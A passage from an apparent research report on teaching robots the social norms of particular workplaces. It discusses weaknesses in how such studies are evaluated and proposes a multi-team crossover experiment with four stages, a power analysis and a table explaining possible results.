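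The remedy is to ask members of the community who did not teach the robot. Their answers also indicate a limit on how well the robot can do. If the average member of staff agrees with the majority in 80% of cases, we should not expect a robot that copies one of them to do better.

Another weakness is that researchers often test a robot in the same situations they used to teach it. Olson and Forbus asked their program about the same norms it had just read, and the tutor in Plymouth played the same game throughout. A robot that has learned "always knock" will pass every test in which knocking is correct. To find out whether it has learned when to knock, researchers have to test it in new rooms, with new people, and in cases where knocking would be wrong. NormGym's separate test episodes are a good example to follow, but they take place on a grid.

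Ethics limits which offences researchers can study, however many participants they recruit. They can have a robot bump into a table and swear about it, as in *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025), but they can't have it read out a patient's diagnosis to see who objects. Most of what they know about people's reactions therefore comes from mild offences, and reactions to serious ones may differ in kind as well as in strength. For example, someone who complains at once about a rude remark might freeze when a robot does something frightening.

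Researchers can use films, actors and virtual reality to study worse violations, but people's imagined behaviour differs from their real behaviour. For serious prohibitions, it would be safer for designers to write the rules in advance and test whether the robot obeys them.

### A more convincing experiment

A good experiment has to show that a robot learned the norms of a particular community from its members. The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the robot is generally polite, perhaps because of a pretrained model. Researchers can rule this out by teaching one copy of the robot in team A and another in team B, then testing both copies in both teams. If each copy fits its own team better than the other copy does, general politeness can't explain the difference.

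The teams could be offices or hospital wards of about 20 staff, and the robot could deliver post or supplies. The norms should be mild ones on which workplaces differ, such as whether to knock on a half-open door or speak aloud in a shared room. The experiment would have four stages:

1. **Measure the norms.** In each team, 12 randomly chosen members privately judge 40 situations. They say whether an action is required, optional or forbidden, and whether they would object if somebody got it wrong. If at least nine agree, the answer counts as the team's norm. The researchers then pair teams that disagree about at least ten of the situations.
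2. **Teach the robot.** The other eight members teach it for six weeks in whatever way they like. They cover half of the situations, and the researchers keep back the rest, which involve the same norms in different rooms or with different people present. An operator can stop the robot for safety but can't choose its actions, and every stop counts as an error.
3. **Test it.** The researchers switch off learning and run four versions of the program on the same physical robot, in random order. One learned from this team, one learned from the paired team, one had no teaching, and one has the team's norms as written instructions. Neither the staff nor the people scoring the recordings know which version is running. The test uses the situations that the researchers kept back, including some where the usual action would be wrong.
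4. **Measure the norms again.** The same 12 people repeat their judgements, in case the robot has changed what the team considers appropriate.

The researchers would register the main result in advance as how much better a team's own copy follows the team's norms than the swapped copy does. They would average this advantage over the two teams in each pair and treat the pair as the unit of analysis, since colleagues influence each other. With 16 pairs, they would have about an 85% chance of detecting a large effect (an average advantage of 0.8 standard deviations). Detecting a medium effect would take 34 pairs. They should also report every visit the robot missed because it was stuck or out of power.

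The other versions help to explain the result:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The team's own copy beats the swapped copy | The robot learned something specific to that team |
| Both taught copies beat the untaught one equally | It learned general manners |
| The copy with written instructions also does badly | It can't recognise the situations or carry out the right action |
| The team's own copy follows the norms but staff dislike it | It learned the norms, and something else about it bothers people |

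Sixteen pairs means 32 teams, which is too many for one laboratory. Eight laboratories in different countries could each take two pairs, which would also widen the range of communities. The staff would still know that they were in a study, and teams that volunteer may be more patient with robots than most teams. A single laboratory could begin with one pair to find out whether the robot keeps working for six weeks and whether busy people take the time to teach it.
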